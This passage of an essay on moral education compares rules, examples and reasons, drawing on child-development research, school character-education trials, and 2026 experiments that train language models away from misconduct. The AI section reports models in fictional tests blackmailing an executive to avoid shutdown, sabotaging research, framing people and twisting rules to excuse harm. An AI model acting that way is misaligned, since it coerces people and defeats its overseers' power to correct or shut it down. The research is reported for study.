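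A pupil might also obey only the letter of the rule, removing the banknotes before handing in the wallet and pointing out that nobody mentioned the contents. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about Nichols's research, compares such cases to a legal loophole, where a badly drafted law fails to serve its purpose. The teacher can add "with everything still in it" and "on the same day", but each addition makes the rule harder for a six-year-old to remember.

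### Learning from corrected examples

A teacher who marks her pupils' verdicts on example cases doesn't have to write a rule. Statisticians can describe this kind of learning precisely, and engineers use much the same method to train machines on moral labels.

Let *x* be a case, described by facts such as whose property it is and who is watching, and let *y* be the teacher's verdict. The learner looks for a function *f*, which is a way of getting from the facts to a verdict. The loss *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) measures her mistake. In the simplest version, it is 0 if her verdict matches the teacher's and 1 if it doesn't. After *n* cases, she picks the function with the lowest average error:

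(1/*n*) × [*L*(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + *L*(*f*(*x*₂), *y*₂) + … + *L*(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

No child does this calculation, but the formula is useful because it isolates what correction alone can teach, which is to agree with the teacher as often as possible.

Suppose the teacher has marked four cases, and somebody was watching in all of them. Rule A is "return what is not yours". Rule B is "return what is not yours if somebody saw you find it".

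| Case | Someone else's? | Witness? | Teacher's verdict | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet in a busy corridor | Yes | Yes | Return | Return | Return |
| Glove that a stranger drops in the street | Yes | Yes | Return | Return | Return |
| Umbrella on a full bus | Yes | Yes | Return | Return | Return |
| Finder's own pencil case in a full classroom | No | Yes | Keep | Keep | Keep |
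| New case: wallet in an empty corridor | Yes | No | Return | Return | Keep |

Over the first four cases, both rules have an average error of 0, so the formula gives the learner no reason to prefer either. A teacher marking the answers would think that pupils using Rule A and Rule B had learned the same lesson. The rules give different answers only in the empty corridor case, which leaves Rule A's average error at 0 but raises Rule B's to 1/5.

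The learner needs more varied examples. Four hundred more cases with witnesses would not have helped, because both rules give the right verdict in all of them. Two yes-or-no facts, whether something belongs to someone else and whether there is a witness, make four kinds of case. The teacher's first four examples include only two of these kinds. A rule can give either verdict on each of the other two, so four different rules fit the examples. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence is compatible with more than one conclusion. Ten such facts would make 1,024 kinds of case, so there are soon too many to cover.

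A teacher is least likely to see the conduct that most needs correcting. Even if the teacher asks pupils in class what they would do in an empty corridor and marks their answers, a pupil who behaves well only when watched will give the right answer because the teacher is there.

The formula also measures agreement with the teacher whether or not the teacher is right, so a pupil with a perfect score will have copied any mistakes in the marking. The formula doesn't measure motive, so Kant's merchant would also have an average error of 0.

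People can be corrected by the outcomes of their decisions as well as by a teacher. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* describes experiments in which people worked through 13 moral dilemmas. For some participants, following a moral rule tended to produce the better outcome, and for others, weighing costs against benefits did. The participants for whom rules worked learned less from their experience, probably because the relevant rule differed from one dilemma to the next, whereas weighing costs and benefits is a single method that applies to all of them. If so, corrected examples generalise best when they share one pattern, which a varied set of moral rules may not provide.

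### How people guess the scope of a rule

Yet children learn rules from a few examples, usually without anyone listing the cases a rule does not cover, so they must be using more than the formula. Nichols and his colleagues have tried to find out what else learners use by teaching people invented rules.

*Learning social rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) starts from the distinction between doing something and allowing it to happen. Participants saw examples of rule-breaking in which somebody's action caused an outcome. They applied the rule to other actions with other outcomes, but not to people who had failed to prevent an outcome, unless the examples included such failures. A teacher whose cases are all about people who keep others' property may therefore not teach her pupils to speak up when a friend pockets someone's wallet.

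Partington, Nichols and Kushnir studied whom people think a rule applies to. They showed 480 American adults an island with about 100 inhabitants from two imaginary groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About a third of each group wore ribbons. A video then showed four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and labelled each as breaking a rule. Participants judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too. In another version, 120 children aged five to eight did the same task.

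The examples fit both a narrow rule (no ribbons for Glerks) and a broad one (no ribbons for anybody), so average error can't distinguish them, but probability can. If Glerks are 20 percent of the population and the rule covers everyone, four violations picked at random would all involve Glerks only once in 625 times (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the rule covers only Glerks, all four must involve Glerks. The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 625 to 1. If Glerks are 80 percent of the population, the broad rule would produce four Glerks about 41 percent of the time, so the examples favour the narrow rule by only about 2.4 to 1. Among rules that fit the examples, the one covering the fewest cases gets the most support, which statisticians call the size principle.

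The table compares how often people applied the rule to the other group with how often an ideal learner would if she started out thinking both rules equally likely.

| Size of the group in the examples | Ideal learner | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the island | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% of the island | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% of the island | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Adults were more willing to extend the rule when the examples came from a larger group, as the size principle predicts. Seven- and eight-year-olds did the same, but most five- and six-year-olds applied the rule to everybody in either case. Adults and children chose the broad rule far more often than the ideal learner would. They seem to start out expecting rules to apply widely.

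So people are not as helpless as the formula suggests when several rules fit the examples equally well. But the size principle undermines the wallet lesson. If about half of all finds have a witness, and the teacher's eight examples of things to return all have one, the examples favour Rule B over Rule A by 256 to 1. A pupil who reasoned well about probability and thought the examples were chosen at random would conclude that witnesses matter. Her expectation that rules apply widely protects her from this mistake. She might also realise that the teacher picked cases with witnesses because they made better stories.

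Such expectations may come from experience. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, taught some participants three rules against causing an outcome, and others three rules that also forbade allowing it. The second group was more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing an outcome. In another experiment, learning three such rules had more effect than learning one. By the same logic, a child whose parents have always expected honesty, whether or not anyone was watching, should expect the next rule to apply when she is alone too. A child who has suffered for breaking rules only when somebody caught her might expect it to apply only when she could be caught, which would fit the lying that Talwar and Lee found at the punitive school.

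These experiments tested whether people could work out a rule, and the participants had nothing to gain from getting it wrong. Someone who finds a wallet, however, would be better off if the rule were narrow. Lind's and Stanley's research suggests that people are poor judges of arguments that count against them, and they may be no better at judging examples.

### What a stated reason adds

Suppose the teacher marks the first wallet case and adds, "because it still belongs to him, and he'll be looking for it." Both facts hold whether or not anyone is watching. The pupil can now reject Rule B without having seen a case in an empty corridor, and she can work out what to do when a cashier gives her too much change. She learns from the reason which facts in the examples matter, which she might not learn from many more examples.

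Giving a reason can also change what kind of instruction a learner thinks she has received. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* discusses the made-up command "Don't *dax*!" From this alone, a learner can't tell whether daxing is forbidden or merely unwise, like approaching a rattlesnake. If somebody adds that daxing will injure other people, she also learns what the act does.

According to *Learning social rules*, someone who knows a rule's purpose can also improve the rule, by extending it to new cases that serve the purpose and revising it where it fails. Its example is laws that let men but not women vote or own property. It is hard to think of a purpose for such a law that applies only to men and is less arbitrary than one that applies only to people with even-numbered birthdays. A pupil taught with correctly labelled examples of the law would have learned the restriction perfectly.

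Joshua May makes a similar objection to Nichols's theory. The learner's evidence is mostly what parents or society treat as a violation, and their judgments may be wrong. May argues that American attitudes to gay people changed partly because people who loved a gay son or daughter noticed that they couldn't consistently respect that child's relationship and condemn other gay relationships. They had to correct their own earlier verdicts without anyone giving them new labels.

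But reasons, like examples, are open to interpretation. "He'll be looking for it" may not apply to a small coin, and a pupil who wants the money could argue that a rich owner won't bother to look. In that case, she might be more honest if she had been given the rule without the reason. A reason also doesn't settle how much it should count against other reasons, such as the promise to a friend.

People can also have a reason to act well without being motivated by it. Rules may have an advantage here. Nichols argues in *Rational Rules* that representing a rule in a basic way automatically brings some motivation to follow it, which might explain why people obey even pointless rules. The motivation can't be very strong, though, since most people who steal know there is a rule against it.

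### Trials of direct teaching

The American researchers Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May ran the classic study of direct moral teaching in the 1920s. They gave about 11,000 schoolchildren tests in which it seemed safe to cheat. In one, children marked their own papers without knowing that the researchers had already recorded their answers. *Studies in Deceit* (1928), the first of three volumes, reports that a child who cheated in one situation was often honest in another. The correlation between different kinds of cheating averaged only about 0.23. Children who had taken part in programmes meant to teach honesty were not reliably more honest than others. According to Dettmer's *Moral education in public schools*, the final volume (1930) reported that the character education of the time was ineffective.

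Hartshorne and May did not assign children to the programmes at random, so the children who joined may already have differed from the rest. A single cheating test is also a crude measure, and later psychologists found that children looked more consistent when several tests were combined. The study's great strength is that it measured conduct. Hartshorne and May concluded that neither urging children to be honest nor discussing ideals of honesty with them necessarily affects what they do.

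Eighty years later, the US Department of Education's research institute published a much stronger test in *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development* (2010). At each of seven sites, researchers randomly assigned 10 to 18 primary schools either to adopt a programme or to carry on as before. The programmes included Positive Action, Second Step and Promoting Alternative Thinking Strategies (PATHS). They combined lessons on character with training in social and emotional skills, so they taught more than rules. The study followed 6,660 pupils at 84 schools from third to fifth grade.

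Ruby and Doolittle (2010) found no evidence that the programmes improved pupils' social and character development. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one estimate in twenty will look significant by chance even if a programme does nothing. The last column shows the number expected by chance.

| Analysis | Estimates | Significant | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programmes together, year by year | 60 | 2 | 3 |
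| Single programmes, year by year | 420 | 16 | 21 |
| Single programmes, growth over time | 126 | 6 | about 6 |

Of the 16 significant results for single programmes, nine were beneficial and seven harmful. When the researchers divided pupils by gender or by initial risk of problems, they found more significant results than chance would produce, but Ruby and Doolittle did not conclude that the programmes had improved outcomes for any of these groups.

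This was a direct comparison of a programme with normal schooling, but normal schooling also included moral teaching. Education Week (2010) reports that 68 to 72 percent of teachers in the programme schools used an activity related to a character goal, compared with 20 to 36 percent in the other schools. Greta Massetti, who led the research in Buffalo, told On Board (*Study questions effectiveness of character education*, 2010) that schools there used many of the same strategies whether or not they were in the programme. According to Education Week, the programmes also did not change teachers' own habits, such as showing pupils how to be polite. If Aristotle is right about how character forms, that may be why the extra lessons achieved so little.

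Later research on PATHS supports the same conclusion. *The effectiveness of Promoting Alternative Thinking Strategies program* (Shi, Cheung and Ni, 2022) combined 20 studies covering more than 30,000 participants. The programme improved social and emotional skills by 0.16 standard deviations, but it improved helpful behaviour by only 0.04 and reduced conduct problems by only 0.06.

Character education as a whole looks somewhat better. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of character education programs* (Brown, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) combined 214 studies with about 307,500 participants and found an average benefit of 0.24 standard deviations. It also found signs that disappointing results were missing from the published research, and correcting for this lowered the estimate but left it above zero. Kohlberg's dilemma discussion was one of three programmes with above-average effects in several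 assessments.

That last result does not show that argument works better than instruction. The studies of dilemma discussion and those of other programmes had different pupils, teachers and tests, and each compared its programme with its own control group, not with the other programmes. Unlike the federal trial, the dilemma studies usually did not measure behaviour.

The choice of outcome can greatly affect the size of the measured gain. *The effect of values education on students' attitudes toward values* combines 62 postgraduate theses from Turkey and reports an average gain of 1.55 standard deviations, more than six times the figure that Brown and colleagues found. In one study of middle-school pupils, the gain was 7.5 standard deviations, which would leave almost no overlap between pupils who had the lessons and those who did not. These studies measured attitudes to values, and pupils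 who have just been taught that honesty is important know which answers are expected on a questionnaire about it.

### Rules against cases

Research-ethics training allows a closer comparison of rules and cases. Some courses mainly teach scientists the official standards on matters such as plagiarism and authorship, while others have them work through realistic problems. In *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (2009), Alison Antes and colleagues combined 26 evaluations and found an average gain of about 0.4 standard deviations. Interactive courses built around cases tended to do better than others.

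In *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training*, Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues (2022) found a more complicated pattern across 30 studies. Courses that had participants discuss and apply ethical standards were good at increasing knowledge, but the courses that succeeded on other outcomes tended not to cover the standards. The most effective courses got participants emotionally involved in working out how to deal with a problem. Courses that relied mainly on intellectual deliberation did significantly worse.

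That finding is awkward for rule-based teaching. It is also awkward for the claim about moral learning, because deliberating about ethical problems is close to what supporters of classroom argument recommend. The results fit Hoffman's view that a reason needs a feeling to go with it.

They are not strong evidence, however, because both meta-analyses compare separate courses, and nobody randomly assigned scientists to learn from rules or from cases. A course that uses cases may also have smaller groups or a more enthusiastic teacher. Katsarov and colleagues found that several conclusions of earlier reviews, such as the advantage of teaching one discipline at a time, did not hold when they analysed several course features together. The cases were also not corrected examples in the strict sense, because they came with discussion, and a scientist who discusses a disputed authorship with colleagues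 hears reasons as well as a verdict.

Randomised trials give firmer evidence that ethics teaching has an effect. In *Education is Effective in Improving Students' Ethical and Moral Outcomes*, Basarkod, Cahill and colleagues (2024) combined 66 trials, with nearly 10,000 students from primary school to university, and found improvements in moral sensitivity, judgment, motivation and character. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, describes a larger set of 92 trials. In 54 of these, researchers compared students who had ethics lessons with students who had none, which cannot show whether one method is better than another. In the other 38, they compared different kinds of ethics teaching directly. The benefits the centre describes are recognising ethical issues, giving better reasons and wanting to do the right thing, so the method that most improves those outcomes might not be the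 one that leads people to return more wallets.

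## What happens when language models are taught with reasons?

Ethics courses usually differ in their pupils and teachers as well as their methods, so it is hard to tell whether teaching with reasons works better than teaching with rules or examples. Experiments on language models, the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly avoid this problem. Researchers can make identical copies of a model, train each copy on different material, and give them all the same test. Any difference in the results must then come from the training material or from chance. Researchers can't do this with children, and models are so unlike children that the results may not apply to them.

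A language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a vast amount of writing, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of material to shape its behaviour. That material may be examples to imitate. In reinforcement learning, developers instead score the model's own answers and make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

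Liwei Jiang and colleagues used the supervised approach to train Delphi, an early moral system, on a large collection of people's verdicts on everyday situations. More than one pattern can fit such labels, as with the pupil whose wallet examples all had witnesses. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) note in *Consistency Is Not Validity* that a model can predict verdicts on short stories by relying on surface cues.

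### Right actions, and reasons for them

The most direct comparison of examples with and without reasons comes from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Its researchers had found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model handling an organisation's email learns that the man about to shut the model down is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In others, the model could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

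In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 percent of the tests. They first trained it on about 10,000 answers to similar dilemmas, all of which avoided the unethical option. This lowered the rate only to 15 percent. They then generated new answers by giving the model extra instructions to think about its values, and removed those instructions before training. These answers also avoided the unethical option, but more of them gave ethical reasons for avoiding it. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

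| Training material | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Right actions in similar dilemmas (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Right actions with ethical reasons (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| Right actions with ethical reasons (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice without the final rewriting of the answers | 19% |

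The number of examples does not explain the difference between 15 and 3 percent, because the results were similar when the researchers cut every set to 8,000. But the most effective instructions told the model to oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules, and leave final decisions to humans. The answers they produced therefore differed from the other set in the attitudes they expressed as well as in their reasons, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

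The advice data worked even better for its size. In it, a user faces the dilemma, such as whether to break a norm to achieve a reasonable goal, and the model only recommends what to do. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as a set of test-like dilemmas 28 times larger. (Kutasov and colleagues report the resulting misconduct rate as zero in their introduction, but their later figures imply about 1 percent.) The advice-trained model also had the lowest overall rate of misconduct in a broader assessment, where copies trained on the test-like dilemmas did worse.

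So training the model to advise others also improved its own behaviour when it had an incentive to act unethically. Ethics professors, who also spend a lot of time on other people's dilemmas, behave no better than their colleagues. Learning to give advice may affect a model's conduct more because the model both advises and acts by producing text, and the same training changes both.

Before training on advice, the model might describe the threat in the blackmail test as "an ethical gray area" in its written reasoning and then recommend it. In one example after the training, it lists five options, including blackmail, telling the leadership about the affair, and complying with the shutdown. It considers what is wrong with several of them and decides to comply. This looks like the result supporters of moral argument hope for, in which a learner works through the alternatives in a case nobody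 taught it.

### Which reasons?

The last row of the table complicates these findings. To write the advice, the researchers had Claude draft a user's question, improve it, and answer it under instructions to follow Anthropic's "constitution", a document describing the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Claude then reread the exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that part as closely as possible. The misconduct rate rose only to 2 percent when the researchers skipped improving the questions, but it rose to 19 percent, nearly as high as with no training, when they skipped the final rewriting.

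The unrevised answers were also advice on ethical dilemmas, and presumably many of them gave reasons. If so, just including reasons achieved very little, and the difference in results came from the reasons' quality or content. The rewriting may also have changed the recommendations, the tone, or how thoroughly the answers dealt with the problem. Kutasov and colleagues think that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning rather than just correct answers. The results fit that explanation, but a stricter test would keep the recommendations fixed and vary only the reasons.

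The advice could discuss several options, but the rewriting steered it towards what the constitution supports. So it didn't teach by exposure to arguments for alternatives either, and was closer to the directive teaching that Hand favours for settled moral questions.

There are also signs that the model did not fully internalise what it learned. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on documents about the constitution, models gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?"

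Anthropic trained the models, designed most of the tests and published the results, so it had an interest in the outcome. Kutasov and colleagues call for other laboratories to repeat the work. They caution that their tests cover a limited number of situations and that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

### Values before behaviour

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns more from examples if it has first been trained on the reasons for them. The work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic but used other companies' models. In a deliberately trivial experiment, they trained two copies of a model on documents explaining the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to valuing affordability, and the other's to a love of American culture. They then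 taught both copies the preferences.

The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The cheese examples fit either value, and the earlier documents determined which one each copy generalised from. A stated reason might do the same with the wallet cases. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* adds that the documents had to say that the preferences followed from the value, and that mentioning both in the same documents wasn't enough.

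In a more serious experiment, researchers trained two models on documents about how to respond to being replaced. The documents explained how fear of termination can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary conversations that showed good behaviour. In tests like the blackmail scenario, misconduct fell from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in the other. Training on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, reduced it only to 48 and 14 percent respectively.

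Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to these results. This fits the view that reasons and practice work better together than separately. However, reading the documents first may help less as practice increases. With enough conversations that included reasoning, one of the models reached almost the same low rate without the documents.

Li and colleagues also compared reasons with more detailed rules. They wrote three guides around the same five rules. One gave the rules alone, another explained the values behind them, and a third, as long as the second, divided each rule into many smaller ones. Both longer guides reduced misconduct more than the short one. Explanations were better than extra rules at preventing models from twisting their rules to justify harm. One model did this in 20 percent of cases with the short guide, 12 percent with the extra rules and 2 percent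 with the explanations.

The Decoder gives an example of a model twisting a rule meant to prevent irreversible actions. The model counts its own deletion as one and uses this to excuse a harmful act. The pupil who hands in an emptied wallet does much the same. Explaining a rule makes its purpose harder to ignore, but the longer set of rules also performed well, so careful writing can improve plain instructions too.

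### When the lesson faded

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had less success with documents. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), its researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose well, a second copy on the same number about systems that chose badly, and a third on neither set. The documents included the system's reasons for avoiding the alternative. The researchers then trained all three copies further in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but not in safe behaviour.

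On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In more realistic tests, the difference mostly disappeared. The copy that had read about good choices and the copy that had read about bad choices did about equally well on five of seven sets of chat tests, and each did better on one of the other two sets. Both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither. When the copies had to carry out tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.

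The researchers suggest that reading about the subject at all may have mattered more than the choices described. That would count against the view that a model learns from the better argument. But the experiment did not include conversations showing good behaviour, which Li's models needed, so it is a weak test of combining reasons with practice.

Later training probably affects whether these benefits last. Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but this training rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed in the same direction as the documents. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a model that learned values from documents lost its advantage after 5,000 examples of unrelated training. If this pattern holds, models need continued practice, as Aristotle thought adults do.

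It is also hard to predict which other behaviour a lesson will affect. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained copies of several models on one value at a time, then tested them on other values. They took the values from Anthropic's constitution. Let *a* be how far a model acts on some value before the training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *a*′ the same figure afterwards. The spread of the lesson to that value is:

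(*a*′ − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*) if the figure rises, or (*a*′ − *a*) ÷ *a* if it falls

Suppose a model scores 0.6 for honesty, and training in kindness raises that score to 0.8. The spread is 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5, so the training closed half the remaining gap to 1. If the honesty score instead fell to 0.45, the drop would be divided by the original score, giving a spread of −0.15 ÷ 0.6 = −0.25.

The similarity of two values' descriptions hardly predicted how much a lesson spread between them (a correlation of 0.05). Measurements of the model's internal activity while it applied each value predicted the spread much better (0.45). Liu and colleagues mention earlier research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories, which would be hard to guess from the word "empathy".

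This experiment taught values through examples and preferences, so it does not show how lessons with explicit reasons generalise. Still, it gives reason not to assume that a model will apply a principle to the cases a reader would think it covers.

### Arguing from five frameworks

The study by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind comes closest to exposing a model to arguments for alternatives. They wanted to know whether learning to argue well leads to judging well. They used a larger model to find dilemmas in four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*. A logic program then checked that a person in each dilemma could fulfil either of two duties but not both, and 156 passed.

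A small model argued each dilemma from five ethical positions: Kantian duty, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. This produced 780 tasks. For each task, the model wrote eight answers and picked the better-argued answer in every pair, without being told which action was right. It compared each pair in both orders, and an inconsistent choice counted as a tie.

The researchers turned these choices into a strength, *s*, for each answer. In their formula, the chance that answer *i* beats answer *j* is:

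exp(*sᵢ*) ÷ [exp(*sᵢ*) + *ν* × exp(*sⱼ*)]

Here *ν* is a number greater than 1 that allows for ties. If two answers are equally strong and *ν* is 2, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, and the chance of a tie is also one in three. The training lowers an answer's score for being longer than the others, then compares the score with the average of the other seven. An answer that scores 1.0 when the others average 0.2 has an advantage of 0.8, and the training makes answers like it more likely. This rewards an answer for beating the others, whether or not its verdict is correct.

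De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model on other material:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options came in a different order | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with whoever told the story, from both sides | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

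The model became much more decisive, and the order of the options affected it less. But it was almost as likely as before to agree with whichever party to a dispute was telling the story, which researchers call sycophancy. It accepted users' assumptions more often and was slightly worse at finding the moral of a fable. Consistency is an attractive measure because a computer can check it without needing a set of right answers, but here it improved without any improvement in moral judgment.

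The model's language also changed during training. Words such as "must" and "should" became more common, and "because" and "though" became rarer, whichever ethical position the model argued from. The researchers warn that the method could produce "persuasive rationalizations for a predetermined verdict", which is what Haidt thinks people do when they reason like lawyers.

The model could already judge argument quality to some extent before training. When it gave the same answer whichever argument came first, it agreed with human readers about which of two human-written arguments was better in 78.5 percent of cases, and in 93 percent where the readers' preference was strongest. So a learner may recognise good arguments, and get better at producing them, without getting better at judging the underlying question.

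Of these experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence against the claim, but it tested only one kind of exposure. The model compared eight answers written from the same ethical position, so it never weighed a Kantian argument against a utilitarian one. One model also wrote and judged everything, so there were no sincere opponents of the kind Mill wanted, and no partners like those who challenged Berkowitz's students.

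The evidence is also narrow. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one size of model and ran each version of the training once. Two variations both made the model more consistent without improving its judgment, so this result is less likely to be an accident. The fall of three percentage points on the fable test is modest, and the measure is debatable because it accepts only one official moral for each story. All the tests concern judgments or advice, so they don't show whether the model would have blackmailed Kyle.

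Examples did surprisingly well in comparison. When the researchers put four carefully chosen examples into the untrained model's instructions, it changed its verdict when the order of the options changed in only 2.1 percent of cases, and its rate of sycophancy fell to 26.8 percent. Four random examples also improved consistency but did not reduce sycophancy. But with the chosen examples, the model accepted the user's framing in 29 percent of cases, far more often than after any of the training in argument.

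### Moral reasons or moral style?

If training can change how a model talks about ethics without improving its judgment, fluent moral explanations are poor evidence of moral learning. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about models in general. The researchers gave 13 models six familiar dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma, and had other models assign the answers to Kohlberg's stages of moral development.

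| Kohlberg stage | Models' answers | Typical adults (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4% | 30% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

The models gave answers at the highest two stages 86 percent of the time. Small models did so almost as consistently as large ones, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference. The stage also hardly varied from one dilemma to another, whereas people tend to reason differently about different subjects. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They suspect that models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning from training that rewards it, without the development that normally leads people to reason that way.

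They are right that a high stage score proves little about a model, but that doesn't show the model isn't reasoning. A model that has read a great deal of moral philosophy doesn't need to pass through a childhood stage of fearing punishment, and these dilemmas are famous enough for it to have seen them many times. Unfamiliar problems would be a better test of whether it is reasoning.

Kasat and colleagues also report that some models justified their choices at stage 5 or 6 but chose actions typical of stage 3 or 4. This looks like a judgment–action gap, but such a gap is hard to measure with Kohlberg's scale, which classifies reasons rather than actions. For most of the models, reasons and choices matched fairly well. The blackmail tests are more informative about conduct because they record what a model does when it has something to gain.

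Pressure can reveal a similar gap. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, found that moral training made the largest model tested better at resisting pressure, though not fully resistant, but lowered its accuracy on an ethics test by about 11 percentage points.

### Can anyone bring up a machine?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against comparing AI training to good parenting well before today's language models existed. He called the mistake the "detached lever fallacy", after a science-fiction story in which a captain captures an alien ship that can pass through solid objects. The captain moves the lever that controls this power to his own ship, expecting it to work there. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery underneath.

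Yudkowsky argues that a kind upbringing helps to make a child kind because human brains have evolved to respond to it that way. People overlook the brain's contribution because it is hidden and much the same in every child, whereas upbringings visibly differ. He compares this to an animal that grows thick fur in cold weather, which happens only because the animal has inherited a way of detecting cold and responding to it. An arbitrary computer program has inherited no such response to affection or scolding, so in his view kind parents would not make it kind.

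Supporters of "model raising", who want developers to build values into a model from early in its training, can reply that a language model, unlike an arbitrary program, learns by imitating human writing and so may have acquired some human patterns of response. One suggestion is therefore to train models on children's literature before harder texts. *Alignment midtraining for animals* describes research that gives the reply some support. Models trained on specific kinds of bad behaviour took on a generally bad character, as if they had inferred what sort of person acts like that.

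Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried a similar approach. They wrote roughly 12,000 stories about AI characters with good "mental health", who set boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to other documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, but the researchers acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked just as well.

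The reply shows that language models might have the capacity to learn ethical behaviour from reasons, but not which teaching methods engage it. Researchers have to test each method, and the results so far are mixed. Explaining values before showing behaviour helped Li's models, as one might expect with a child, but teaching empathy had odd effects that most parents wouldn't expect.

Critics also dispute who the parents would be. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a review of De Kai's book *Raising AI*, assigns that role first to the engineers who train a model and then to the companies that deploy it. It compares users to the neighbourhood a child grows up in, which has some influence but less responsibility. The reviewer objects to a builder of AI talking like an absent parent who blames the environment for how his child turned out.

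Yudkowsky's warning also applies in the other direction. If reasons improve a model's conduct, the process is very different from a conversation with a child. Three million tokens is roughly two million words of ethical advice, and the model cannot opt out of any of it. Training makes the model more likely to produce similar text, even if it would have rejected the advice beforehand. In that respect, even the lessons full of reasons resemble habituation more than persuasion. They come closest to Curren's proposal that giving reasons should itself be one of the habits a learner acquires.

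## Can exposure to arguments make people behave worse?

Training in argument made one language model more consistent but no better at judging moral problems. Plato thought such training could harm people. If arguments can give a learner reasons to act well, other arguments can presumably undermine those reasons or offer excuses for acting badly.

### Plato's warning

In Book 7 of the *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Plato has Socrates complain that the dialectic of his day makes people lawless. In dialectic, people test a claim by question and answer until it fails or they understand why it holds. Socrates still makes it the most advanced subject in the education of his ideal city's future rulers.

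He explains this with a story. A boy grows up in a rich family, surrounded by flatterers. While he believes that the couple raising him are his parents, he respects them and mostly ignores the flatterers. As a young man he discovers that the couple are not his parents, and he can't find his real parents. He then cares less about the couple and starts to live as the flatterers suggest, unless he is unusually decent by nature.

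In Plato's comparison, the couple stand for the beliefs about justice and honour that we grow up with, and the flatterers stand for the pleasures that tempt us to ignore them. Somebody asks a young man what "honourable" means. He repeats what the lawgiver taught him, and the questioner refutes it. After many refutations, he decides that what he used to call honourable is no more honourable than shameful. He no longer respects his old beliefs and has not found better ones, so he does what he finds pleasant.

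Plato thinks the young are especially vulnerable because they treat argument as a sport. He compares them to puppies that enjoy tugging and tearing at anyone who comes near. After refuting many people and being refuted by many, they soon stop believing anything they believed before.

Plato's remedy is to delay the study of dialectic. The future rulers spend their early years on physical training, mathematics and related subjects. Those who have proved steady take up dialectic only at thirty, and study it for five years before going on to public duties. Plato expects people of that age to argue to find the truth, not for the fun of contradicting others.

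Plato had some basis for his concern. In 399 BC an Athenian jury condemned the real Socrates to death on charges that included corrupting the young. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates says that rich young men enjoyed hearing him question people and imitated him. But Plato does not describe anyone whose conduct got worse in the way the *Republic* predicts.

Aristotle also wanted good habits to come before argument, because he thought argument would have too little effect on people with a bad upbringing. Plato instead feared that it would affect people with a good upbringing too strongly.

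Plato warned that refutation weakens people's convictions and that people with weaker convictions behave worse. McGuire's experiments support the first claim, since a single hostile essay greatly reduced students' agreement with beliefs they had never had to defend. The second claim is less certain, because ethics professors spend decades refuting arguments and having their own refuted, yet they seem to behave about as well as their colleagues. Plato could reply that most of them did their serious arguing after their characters had formed.

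### Writing excuses

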